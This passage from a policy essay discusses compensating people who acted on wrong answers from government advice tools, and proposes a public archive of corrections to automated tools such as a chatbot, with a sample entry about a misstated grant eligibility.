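Compensating people for every mistake is harder to justify. A man who took a day off work to visit the wrong office has lost money, but checking thousands of such claims could cost more than paying them. A government could set a minimum loss for compensation and concentrate on cases where an earlier claim date would not help, such as a fee paid for an unnecessary application. It could start with a small fund and publish the number of claims, which would test the Supreme Court's prediction of endless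 litigation.

All these remedies depend on people discovering they received a wrong answer. ACUS recommends a searchable public archive that explains each update or correction to an automated tool. For a chatbot based on a language model, the archive could include serious mistakes that staff have found, with the dates and the correct rule. An entry might read: "Between 3 March and 9 April, GOV.UK Chat told some people who had lived abroad with the armed forces that they could not get the Home Warmth Grant. If you asked about the grant in this period, apply now and we will backdate your claim to the day you asked." Welfare advisers could then look for affected clients, including those who had since deleted the app.
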